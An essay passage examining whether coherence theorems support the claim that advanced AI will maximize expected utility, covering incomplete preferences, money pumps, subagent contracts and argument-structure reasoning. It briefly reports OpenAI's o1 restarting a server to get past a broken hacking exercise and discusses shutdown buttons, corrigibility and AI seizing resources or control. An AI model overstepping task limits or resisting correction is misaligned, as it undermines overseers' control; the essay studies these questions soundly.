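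The theorems differ in other ways, such as whether they take probabilities as given and whether they separate actions from outcomes. They all lead to expected utility, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on those choices. So Yudkowsky's argument has force for anyone who already accepts completeness, but it gives no reason to accept completeness.

Dropping the shared assumption allows for agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete. A reader of Thornley's post conjectured that such an agent would act as if it rolled a die to choose among several utility functions and then followed the one it got. It would prefer one option to another only if every function ranked that option higher. Thornley thought the conjecture sounded right and said that it roughly matched a published theorem. For the egg and the album, one function might give the egg 10, the egg with a dollar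 11 and the album 5, while another gave them 5, 6 and 10. Both rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, but the first ranks the album last and the second ranks it first, so the agent has a gap between the album and each of the other two options.

This helps Yudkowsky a little. Contrary to what he suggested, consistent agents could have a structure other than expected utility, but the alternative is also made out of utility functions. An agent of this kind would still pursue anything that all its functions favoured. Whether that includes gathering power depends on the particular functions, and the theorem does not settle it.

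### The argument without a theorem

Some authors still cite a theorem, as Levine does in the 2026 survey for mathematicians. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But the main argument in the book's online material for expecting AI to be goal-directed doesn't use a theorem.

The central claim, in *Resources for Chapter 3*, is that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers toward it, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer science blog post about the book, identifies this claim as the step to examine. Its author has no doubt that a crafty AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but asks whether we should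 reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* gives the supporting argument, which starts from the work that people want AI to do. An AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much initiative, if the cure turns out to be a simple drug. Cancer looks harder. To cure ageing, an AI would probably have to decide what it needed to know, design and run its own experiments, and keep going when they failed. Companies will keep pushing for systems that can solve such problems, so they will end up with more driven systems.

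The authors offer two pieces of evidence. The first is a hacking exercise in which the server that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy of the server that output the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The second is human evolution. People who persistently pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who didn't, so natural selection left us with many strong desires, though none of them was for evolutionary fitness itself.

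This argument does not require complete preferences. A scientist who can't say whether she would rather have the egg or the album can still spend thirty years on one disease. Humans as a group have reshaped the planet, and several of Thornley's readers doubted that human preferences are complete. If they aren't, a species can become very powerful without satisfying the axioms, and Thornley's criticism does not undermine the claim that powerful AI will be driven.

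But the new argument supports a weaker conclusion than the old one did. It gives a reason to expect systems to persist at hard tasks, but a system can do that and be indifferent to almost everything else. A programming system might understand that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing, and still only write the code, because its training shaped it to do that. The o1 incident is some evidence against being too confident that a persistent system will stay within its task, since the model went outside the exercise as its designers had conceived it. It is one incident, though, and o1 was still trying to complete the exercise.

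Utility functions also still appear in the book's material. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* discusses a toy problem about an AI with two utility functions and a button that switches between them. It denies that real AIs will have utility functions that programmers can set as they please, and compares the problem to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope. It complains that many people concluded from the puzzle that its authors expected AI to be simple and mathematical. The comparison is a fair defence of studying simple cases. However, physicists know from measurement how far a real ball departs from the ideal one, and nobody has comparable measurements for superhuman AI.

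The same page refers to deep structures of planning that are "spotlit by other mathematics", which recalls the many-theorems argument without naming a theorem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the material, reports that an earlier draft stated more directly why the authors were so sure that correctable AI would be hard to build. The real reason was the technical intuitions they had gained from working on such problems. The person who posted the reprint wished that the book had included this sentence, and thought it reasonable for readers without those intuitions to remain unconvinced. The poster argued that such readers could still conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless, because that conclusion requires far less confidence.

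## The view that the loss depends on what the theorem was doing

On an intermediate view, an argument is weaker when a theorem it cites does not apply, and one can estimate how much weaker by working out what the theorem contributed. The forecaster Nuño Sempere came close to this view in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. He pointed out that "coherence theorem" could mean a theorem about some agents with some properties, and such theorems certainly exist. It could also mean a theorem proving that the AI systems people will soon build will optimize utility functions, and nobody has one. Between the two, he added, a theorem might "strongly hint" that these systems will optimize utility functions, because some further reason makes it highly probable. He thought a detailed account of that reason would answer most of Thornley's arguments.

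Sempere doubted that the reason would be easy to supply. When he asks people to score how good various things are, their scores are inconsistent. Fixing this takes so much work that he attempts it only for large projects and organizations, and takes shortcuts even then. An AI might also tolerate some inconsistency if that takes less work than removing it. He could imagine intelligence as a pile of useful makeshift fixes, with more powerful models having more of them. A theorem about perfectly consistent agents would then provide very little evidence about those models.

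### How much confidence to lose

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied a similar problem with safety calculations. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. This is the chance if their argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it isn't, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that their argument is unsound.

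The same formula works for a cited theorem. Let C be the conclusion, for example that advanced AI will behave much like an expected utility maximizer, and let T be the statement that the theorem applies to advanced AI. Then

P(C) = P(C|T) × P(T) + P(C|not T) × P(not T)

where P(C|T) is the probability of C if the theorem applies and P(C|not T) is its probability if the theorem doesn't. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the theorem applies, and would be 95% confident of the conclusion if it did. (The other 5% allows for errors elsewhere, such as in the premise that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies.) If she gives C an even chance without the theorem, her confidence is

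0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.86.

When she learns that the theorem does not apply, it falls to 0.5. The table compares her with two readers who differ from her only in how likely they think C is without the theorem.

| Probability of C without the theorem | Confidence before the news | Confidence after the news | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.68 |

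In general, the loss is P(T) × (P(C|T) − P(C|not T)).

Before the news, these readers would have seemed to agree, since all of them thought the conclusion likely. Afterwards their estimates differ widely because they disagree about P(C|not T), which they had little reason to discuss while they trusted the theorem. None of them has overcorrected, not even the one whose estimate fell to 0.1, if that was his honest estimate of how likely C is on other grounds. He would be overcorrecting if he had good independent reasons to expect C and ignored them because the theorem failed.

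The corresponding number in Ord and colleagues' problem is the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. They considered it the hardest number to estimate, so they asked what it would have to be for a given decision to make sense. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

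People deciding what to do about AI can proceed in the same way. If a precaution is worth taking whenever C is at least 5% likely, all the readers in the table should still take it, and they can do so without settling their disagreement. If it is worth taking only when C is more than 60% likely, two of them should now give it up.

### Why the hypothesis fails

P(C|not T) is an average over all the ways the theorem might fail to apply, and a critic often discovers which one has occurred. Suppose the reader who started at 0.86 thinks that completeness is the only hypothesis in doubt. If it fails, she thinks the AI's preferential gaps are equally likely to be confined to trivial choices, which would make C 90% likely, or to cover most things that matter, which would make C 10% likely. P(C|not T) is therefore 0.5. If she then learns that the gaps exist but are trivial, her confidence in C rises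 from 0.86 to 0.9 even though the theorem doesn't apply, because she has ruled out the kind of failure that worried her.

Ord and colleagues describe two famous errors whose direction could be inferred from their cause. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to supply most of the energy. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactive decay, which produces additional heat. A neglected source of energy means a bigger explosion, and a neglected source of heat means the Earth could have taken longer to cool, so someone who knew what was missing, and not just that there was a mistake, could have told that both answers were too low.

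Similarly, a critic who shows that training leaves AI systems with no preference between most outcomes has found both a fault in the argument for C and a reason to doubt C itself.

### What still follows without the theorem

A theorem is essential to an argument if, without it, the argument no longer supports its conclusion at the strength claimed. The obvious test is to remove the theorem and see what still follows. A distinction from informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language, helps here. Premises are called linked if they support a conclusion only in combination, and convergent if each supports it separately.

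Freeman (2024), in *Reply to Yu and Zenker*, illustrates the difference with a student called Martina. She scored in the 98th percentile, and anyone who did will get a scholarship, so she will get one. These premises are linked. If the premises are instead that she scored in the 98th percentile and that she is a gifted soccer player, they are convergent, and someone who learns that she has never played soccer can still expect her to get the scholarship, though less confidently. According to ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, a reference entry from a French research group, the argumentation scholar Douglas Walton thought the distinction was useful because critics must refute the two kinds differently. A critic can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but has to test every line of support in a convergent one.

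The three-line coherence argument is linked, meaning that its premises support the conclusion only together. Without the theorem, only the premise that advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies remains, and that alone implies nothing about expected utility. The wider case for worrying about AI is mostly convergent, since people also appeal independently to what companies want to build and what training rewards. Thornley and many of his critics can therefore both be right, because he was discussing the three-line argument and they had the wider case in mind.

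A reader can't always tell from an essay's layout which kind of argument it contains. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, discuss the inference that a man has been swimming because his swimsuit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Scholars normally call these premises convergent, which on one common test means that the wet swimsuit is enough by itself to support the conclusion. But if someone adds the premise that a wet swimsuit implies swimming, scholars call that premise and the wet swimsuit linked, meaning that the wet swimsuit is not enough by itself. Yu and Zenker complain that people judge the strength of the support first and derive the structure from it, although the structure was supposed to help them judge the strength.

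This is a problem for a theory of argument structure, but less of one for someone assessing a cited theorem, who has to judge the strength of what remains anyway. It does mean a list of reasons can mislead. If Thornley is right that some agents that don't maximize expected utility can't be exploited, then "Rivals will exploit any AI that doesn't maximize expected utility" fails together with the theorem, even though it looks like a separate reason to expect expected utility maximizers.

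Deleting a premise can also mean either supposing that it is false or only suspending it, which is treating it as neither true nor false. Yu and Zenker review tests of both kinds. Suspending the premise is appropriate when a critic has shown that nobody knows whether AI systems satisfy a hypothesis of the theorem. When a critic has shown that they violate the hypothesis, one should suppose the premise false and check whether any of the remaining premises depended on it.

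Without the theorem, an argument often still supports a conclusion, but a weaker one. Suppose an author claimed that every sufficiently advanced AI must maximize expected utility, and the remaining evidence shows that systems trained on long tasks will probably pursue some goals persistently. The second claim is less certain, covers fewer systems and attributes less to them. The author needed the theorem for the original claim, but whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the author's purpose. It may be enough to argue that companies should test their systems more carefully before release. It cannot show that no possible design could be safe, since a single exception would refute that.

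### Whether a nearby theorem will do

Mathematicians often rescue a result by changing a hypothesis slightly. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, followed one such history in a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils. They have noticed that for many solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids,

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

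The teacher offers a proof. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Then remove the triangles one by one. The teacher says that each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1, as required.

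A pupil objects that taking a triangle from the middle of the network removes one face but no edges or corners. The cube is therefore a counterexample to a step in the proof, although the formula is true of the cube. Lakatos called this a local counterexample. The teacher tries to repair the step by removing only boundary triangles. The pupil then finds an order of removing them that breaks the network in two and changes the total, so the teacher has to add that the order must be suitable.

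Another pupil proposes a solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. The two surfaces together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This refutes the formula itself, at least as a claim about all solids with flat faces, and Lakatos called it a global counterexample. It also refutes the first step of the proof, because the hollow cube can't be stretched flat after one face is cut out.

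An example can be a global counterexample to one claim and only a local counterexample to another. Thornley describes an agent with preferential gaps that remembers what it has turned down and so avoids dominated strategies. If he is right, this agent is a global counterexample to the claim that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. It is only a local counterexample to the claim that advanced AI will behave much like an expected utility maximizer, because refuting that claim would require evidence that advanced AI will resemble Thornley's agent.

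One of Lakatos's pupils, Delta, refuses to give up the formula V − E + F = 2. He says the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron and produces a new definition for each new counterexample. A classmate suggests that he define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring. Someone who answers Thornley by saying that an agent with preferential gaps isn't really an agent, or isn't really advanced, is using the same method. This protects the claim from refutation, but the claim no longer predicts anything about the systems that companies will build.

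A better response is to find the assumption that the counterexample violates and make it a condition of the theorem, as Gregory Currie describes in his discussion of Lakatos. Euler's formula then covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once one face is removed. Similarly, the coherence claim would cover only agents with complete preferences, and its defenders would have to argue separately that advanced AI will have them.

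It also helps to ask what is true of the cases that the condition excludes, because the answer is sometimes almost as good as the original result. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* mentioned that Russell and Isaacs extended the usual results in 2020 to agents that violate continuity. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single utility, and the agent uses the second number only to break ties in the first. For example, an agent that would not accept any chance of death for any sum of money might rank its options first by the chance of survival and then by money. It isn't an expected utility maximizer in the usual sense, but it would guard its survival more stubbornly than most expected utility maximizers would. An author who cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to argue that AI would be relentless therefore loses little if continuity fails in this way.

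Without completeness, the nearby result describes an agent with several utility functions, as in the previous section. The more those functions agree, the closer this result is to the original. If a thousand functions agree about hardly anything, the agent could do almost anything without acting against its preferences.

### The charge of rationalization

People who lose a theorem and keep their conclusion usually say that they have other grounds. A critic may reasonably suspect that they decided on the conclusion first and are now looking for support. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) describes how the case for working on AI risk changed after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped that premise and argued that AI with the wrong goals could take control of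 the future away from human values even if progress is gradual. These are different people, so the change need not mean that anyone swapped one justification for another. But people who stop believing in a danger also tend to stop writing about it, so a field can keep its conclusion through many changes of premise even if all its members are honest.

Yudkowsky (2008), a leading defender of the coherence argument, gives advice in *The Genetic Fallacy* that applies here. He recommends extreme suspicion toward anyone, including oneself, who rejects a source and then finds that all the ideas it suggested were right anyway. People find support everywhere for an idea they already have, so they should doubt every idea that came from the discredited source. But they shouldn't reject those ideas outright, because a belief can have better support than whatever first prompted it. The chemist August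 Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists now have so much experimental evidence for it that the dream doesn't matter.

Suppose defenders of C are clever and motivated, and would find a respectable-looking replacement argument 90% of the time if C were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Then the fact that they found one should raise a reader's confidence in C from 50% to only about 53%. The reader has to examine the argument to learn more from it, and if it turns out to be good, the defenders' motives for looking no longer matter.

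Particle physics has an example of this kind of replacement. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists argued that it was safe because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, and the Moon and stars are still there. After it had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap. Nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the collisions are. They closed the gap with an argument that used the rate at which planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. They found the flaw and the replacement together, but a charge of rationalization would have been beside the point because readers could check the new calculation. Ord and colleagues warn that the calculation depends on a complicated model of planet formation and could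 be wrong too.

If people stated the other grounds before the refutation, as Omohundro did with self-improvement, they can't have invented those grounds in response to it. But an early date doesn't make an argument good, and some people may have examined these grounds less critically because they thought they had a proof.

Independence matters more than timing. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is 4%. If both rest on the same doubtful assumption, it may be close to 20%. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for arranging its arguments so that each covers the case where the one before might fail. It first argues that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they rapidly lost their electric charge, and physicists expect that black holes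 that don't evaporate wouldn't lose their charge either. If they were stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Writers on AI could do the same by saying, when they cite a theorem, what they would still believe if it didn't apply.

### When experts relied on a bad argument

Readers who can't assess the mathematics may believe C partly because experts do. If the experts believe it because of the theorem, their agreement is not a separate reason to believe C, and readers should discount it too when the theorem does not apply. Readers can keep more of their confidence if some experts believe C for other reasons.

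The experts' mistake can also be evidence against C. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* observed that if many people have searched hard for a good argument for a claim and found none, that is strong evidence against it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers would have found a good argument for C by now if C were true, and a 20% chance that they would have found an equally convincing one if C were false. Someone who is 50% confident in C and learns that they have found none should drop to about 33%. If few people have searched, and the two chances are 10% and 5%, their confidence should drop only to about 49%.

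It matters whether the experts knew that their argument was bad. If they knew and used it anyway, they probably had nothing better. The experts who used the coherence argument did not know. Thornley remarked that anyone could have spotted the error by looking up the cited theorems, yet it went uncorrected for more than a decade. That lapse is a good reason to doubt other technical claims that the same writers passed on without checking. It is only weak evidence that they had no better argument, because people who think they have a proof tend to stop looking for other arguments. They have had a reason to look since 2023, and if they now produced only poor arguments, that would count against the conclusion much more.

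## Whether avoiding dominated choices requires maximizing expected utility

The coherence argument could survive without its theorem if every agent that avoids dominated strategies does in fact maximize expected utility, even if nobody has written down a proof. Most of the technical work since 2023 has been about this possibility. It has concentrated on completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms rely on completeness.

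### Preferential gaps

Suppose a collector may take either of two jars, each holding ten one-dollar bills, and is indifferent between them. Any small change to the amount in either jar breaks the tie. If someone adds a bill to one jar, she takes that one. If someone instead removes a bill from it, she takes the other.

She instead has a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album in Thornley's example, so adding or removing a dollar doesn't give her a preference. A large enough change may still give her one, since she might well take the egg if it came with $10,000. Thornley says in *There are no coherence theorems* that human gaps will often close in this way, though a gap doesn't have to.

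If she has to choose and does so at random, she may be indifferent or she may have a gap in her preferences. To tell which, an observer has to repeat the offer with a dollar added to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now take the egg every time. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue that theorists should revise decision theory so that it can guide people who have them.

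### A money pump that the agent can refuse

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discussed it in his 2022 book. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The collector prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. She knows that she will get two offers:

1. She can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If she swapped, she can keep B or swap it for A−.

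Her preferences allow both swaps. If she makes them, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A, so she has pursued a dominated strategy.

The collector doesn't want either of the trades she is offered, whereas a traveller with circular preferences wants every trade in her pump. The collector could keep A at the first step or B at the second without going against any preference, so she only needs a rule for cases that her preferences leave open. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she won't accept A−, so she keeps B.

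Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it excluded Y for being worse than X and she liked Z even less than Y. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and taken X.

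A commenter found a case that the rule handles badly. Suppose an agent turns down $50 in favour of a gamble with a 90% chance of $200 and a 10% chance of nothing. She loses, and someone then offers her $49 for her worthless ticket. Under the rule, she must refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 she turned down. Thornley agreed that this was wrong and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. She can now take the $49. She still has less than she could have had, but that is because she was unlucky, which gives her no reason to change her preferences.

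The rule also covers only options she has already turned down. Suppose she holds A and can swap it for B, and could then swap B for A+, the egg plus a dollar. If she keeps A, she misses A+ without breaking the rule. Thornley later added the condition that she doesn't settle for an option if she will be able to get one she prefers to it.

### Unproved and false

One commenter told Thornley that his essay showed only that nobody had proved the universal claim about dominated strategies, not that it was false. Thornley replied that it is provably false. The collector is a counterexample, because no utility function represents her preferences, yet she can avoid dominated strategies by following a rule.

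The collector is only a local counterexample, in Lakatos's sense, to the claim that advanced AI will behave much like an expected utility maximizer. But any theorem that derives expected utility maximization from avoiding dominated choices needs a hypothesis that excludes her, and anyone who cites the theorem will have to argue that AI systems satisfy that hypothesis. Before Thornley's post, someone might have hoped to prove such a theorem with no assumption about completeness.

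Gustafsson's second pump for completeness relies on a hypothesis of this kind, which he calls decision-tree separability. Under this hypothesis, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson reasons that swapping B for A− at the second step can't be irrational, because the collector doesn't prefer B to A−, and A is out of reach. But the two swaps together are irrational, and an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so the first swap must be the mistake. An agent offered A must therefore take it whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a pump in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose.

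Separability resembles the good advice to ignore sunk costs. Someone who has paid to see a dull film should feel free to leave. But the collector consults the past only when her preferences don't settle the matter, so it never overrules them. The argument about AI also depends on the prediction that advanced systems will satisfy separability by ignoring the options they have passed up. Thornley points out that this prediction is false of any system that follows his rule, and that a system with preferential gaps has a good reason to follow it.

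A commenter objected to Gustafsson's requirement itself. Suppose someone has a gap between apples and bananas, and she can either take a banana now or choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under the requirement, she must take the banana now, because she might otherwise end up with the worse one. But she could choose the apple later. If she were exactly indifferent between apples and bananas, even a tiny risk of ending up with the worse banana would be a reason to take the good one now. With a gap, she isn't indifferent, so that risk doesn't settle the choice. The commenter suspected that the requirement seems plausible only because people imagine a gap as indifference.

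### Appearance, memory and unknown offers

Other readers of *There are no coherence theorems* accepted the rule but doubted that it made much difference. One pointed out that although the collector has a gap in her preferences and remembers her past choices, to an observer she seems to value the egg and the album equally, and after enough choices she will look like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley called these "great points" and later worked out some of the details. Once she has chosen the egg over the album, she must act as if she preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar, but she can still choose either the egg or the album plus a dollar. After a wide enough variety of choices, she would have to act as if her preferences were complete, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

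Until then, an observer could distinguish her from an expected utility maximizer. She might swap the egg for the album, swap the album back for the egg, and then refuse to swap the egg for the album plus a dollar. An expected utility maximizer that made the first two swaps would have to value the egg and the album equally, so it would accept the third.

Another commenter objected that remembering rejected options takes memory an agent might put to better use, and that the rule may not help against an opponent who controls which options the agent has. The universal claim still fails, since an agent with plenty of memory is possible. These objections could make such agents less likely in practice, but I doubt the effect is large, because ranking everything also takes resources and a clever enough opponent would defeat an expected utility maximizer too.

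The assumption that the agent knows its future offers is more troubling, because real agents rarely do. One reader suggested that an agent without this knowledge would do better to treat its gaps as ties. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either. Suppose an agent with complete preferences passes up A because it expects a choice between A− and A+, and then finds that the choice is between A− and something even worse. It takes A− when it could have had A, because it was wrong about the offers. The example shows that completeness doesn't prevent all such losses, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with gaps would have more of them.

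### Contracts between subagents

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that avoiding dominated choices does require maximizing expected utility. They withdraw a claim Wentworth had made four years earlier in *Why Subagents?* He had noticed that a market of utility-maximizing traders can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own. More generally, he thought that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be seen as a committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. Nate Soares convinced him that such a committee does pursue a dominated strategy, because its members could all gain by signing a contract.

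In their example, John and David share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David share a pizza. From time to time, someone offers to replace it with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both like the new one better. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

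Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as they would without the contract. Suppose that without it they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30%, pepperoni 20% and sausage 20%. If the contract shifts ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the figures become 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. David's expected utility rises from 2.4 to 2.5, and John's from 2.3 to 2.4.

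Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with gaps like these always has a reason to make such a contract, or to modify itself equivalently, until its preferences are complete enough for a utility function to describe them. They also list problems with their argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and it needs changes if they learn something about future offers along the way.

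Thornley replied that the trouble comes from the veto and not from the gaps. If John and David can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can accept the anchovy for that reason. If they can't see it, they never learn what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. A designer who knew more than they did might still complete their preferences for them, but this wouldn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p and otherwise picks B. Half the time, B would have led to A+, so picking A is a mistake. The other half of the time, A would have led to B+, so picking B is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is

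0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. The designer can reduce it only by knowing which situation is more common. If the first made up 60% of cases, an agent that always picked B would go wrong only 40% of the time.

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley said the agent is then choosing between A and a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether giving up A leads to B or to A+. The gamble never gives the agent anything it likes less than A, and may give it something it likes more. One commenter thought this made A a dominated choice.

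Thornley rejected the principle behind this because it gives an agent with gaps cyclic preferences. Suppose a gamble gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The album is better than the gamble on heads and not worse on tails, so by the principle the agent must prefer the album. The gamble is better than the egg on tails and not worse on heads, so the agent must prefer the gamble to the egg. By the same reasoning, it must prefer the egg to a second gamble, between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar, and must prefer that second gamble to the album.

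An agent with gaps in its preferences must therefore reject the principle or accept circular preferences. Someone who finds the principle irresistible could conclude that preferences ought to be complete, and this argument would not need a series of trades. Philosophers are still working on such cases. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) presents a puzzle about choice under uncertainty for agents who care about several things and have incomplete preferences, develops a new theory of choice for them, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine a related principle for comparing gambles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

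### Petersen's results

Thornley's proof covers agents that know exactly what they will be offered. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a more general result for agents that choose between whole plans. At each point, the agent picks any plan its preferences allow that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen showed that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The result requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

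Petersen also asked whether the rule would gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and sets off toward the hay. An observer can now predict where the mule will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at random at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences, and that its behavior is what matters for safety. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so its first choice isn't enough to infer a fixed ranking.

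Some completion does occur when the agent meets options it had never considered. Petersen proved a limit on this completion for cases where options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. However many choices the agent makes, at least one option from each class remains, and its choice among these is arbitrary. For example, an agent that can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums, but never an egg with an album, will never have to settle on eggs over albums or albums over eggs.

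This theorem also has a hypothesis that can fail. The collector can't compare the egg with the album, but she would take the egg plus $10,000 over either one. Her options therefore don't fall into separate classes, so Petersen's limit doesn't apply to her. Her gap might last anyway, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

### A counterexample without gaps

The universal claim also fails for a reason unrelated to completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post from May 2023, describes a game in which the player can pass and get 0, or play by naming a whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. The player prefers winning to passing and passing to losing, so the preferences are complete.

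Passing is not dominated, because every number the player might name could be the hidden one. But no expected utility maximizer would pass. Let the utility of losing be −a, of passing 0 and of winning b, with a and b positive. If the player thinks that a number has probability q of being the hidden one, the expected utility of naming it is

b(1 − q) − aq

which is positive whenever q is less than b/(a + b). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some number always has a low enough probability. Naming it is better than passing.

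A commenter complained that a player who turns down such a good bet is obviously leaving money on the table. The author agreed that a stricter standard than dominance might give a better theorem, but pointed out that calling the bet good already assumes that the player assigns probabilities, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to prove. The example is also remote from ordinary life because it needs infinitely many numbers. The post reports that the claim does hold for games decided by a single move, as a consequence of the complete class theorem, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. (The single-move result must assume a limited set of moves, since a player could also name a number in one move.)

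Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, instead look for a restricted setting in which a theorem does hold. In this setting, each action has one certain result, and only the final state has value. If all final states had the same value, any behaviour would be equally good, so the interesting question is whether the agent's behaviour fits final states that differ in value.

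The restriction excludes much of what Thornley's rule relies on. If the collector can reach the egg or the album through either of two rooms, and she takes the egg in one room and the album in the other, no values that rank either item above the other fit both choices. She has lost nothing by her own standards, but a theory that assigns value only to the final state cannot take into account what she turned down on the way. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* thought the theorem looked right but objected that it already assumes an agent trying to maximize utilities assigned to outcomes.

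### What exploitation costs

Even if gaps did make an agent exploitable, it might not be worth getting rid of them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers both claims in the argument, that any agent that violates the axioms is exploitable and that advanced AI won't be exploitable. He disagrees with Thornley about completeness, at least for modelling behaviour, because he suspects that the money pump works there, though he doesn't develop the point. He rejects the first claim for a different reason, which is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the penny does buy a little safety.

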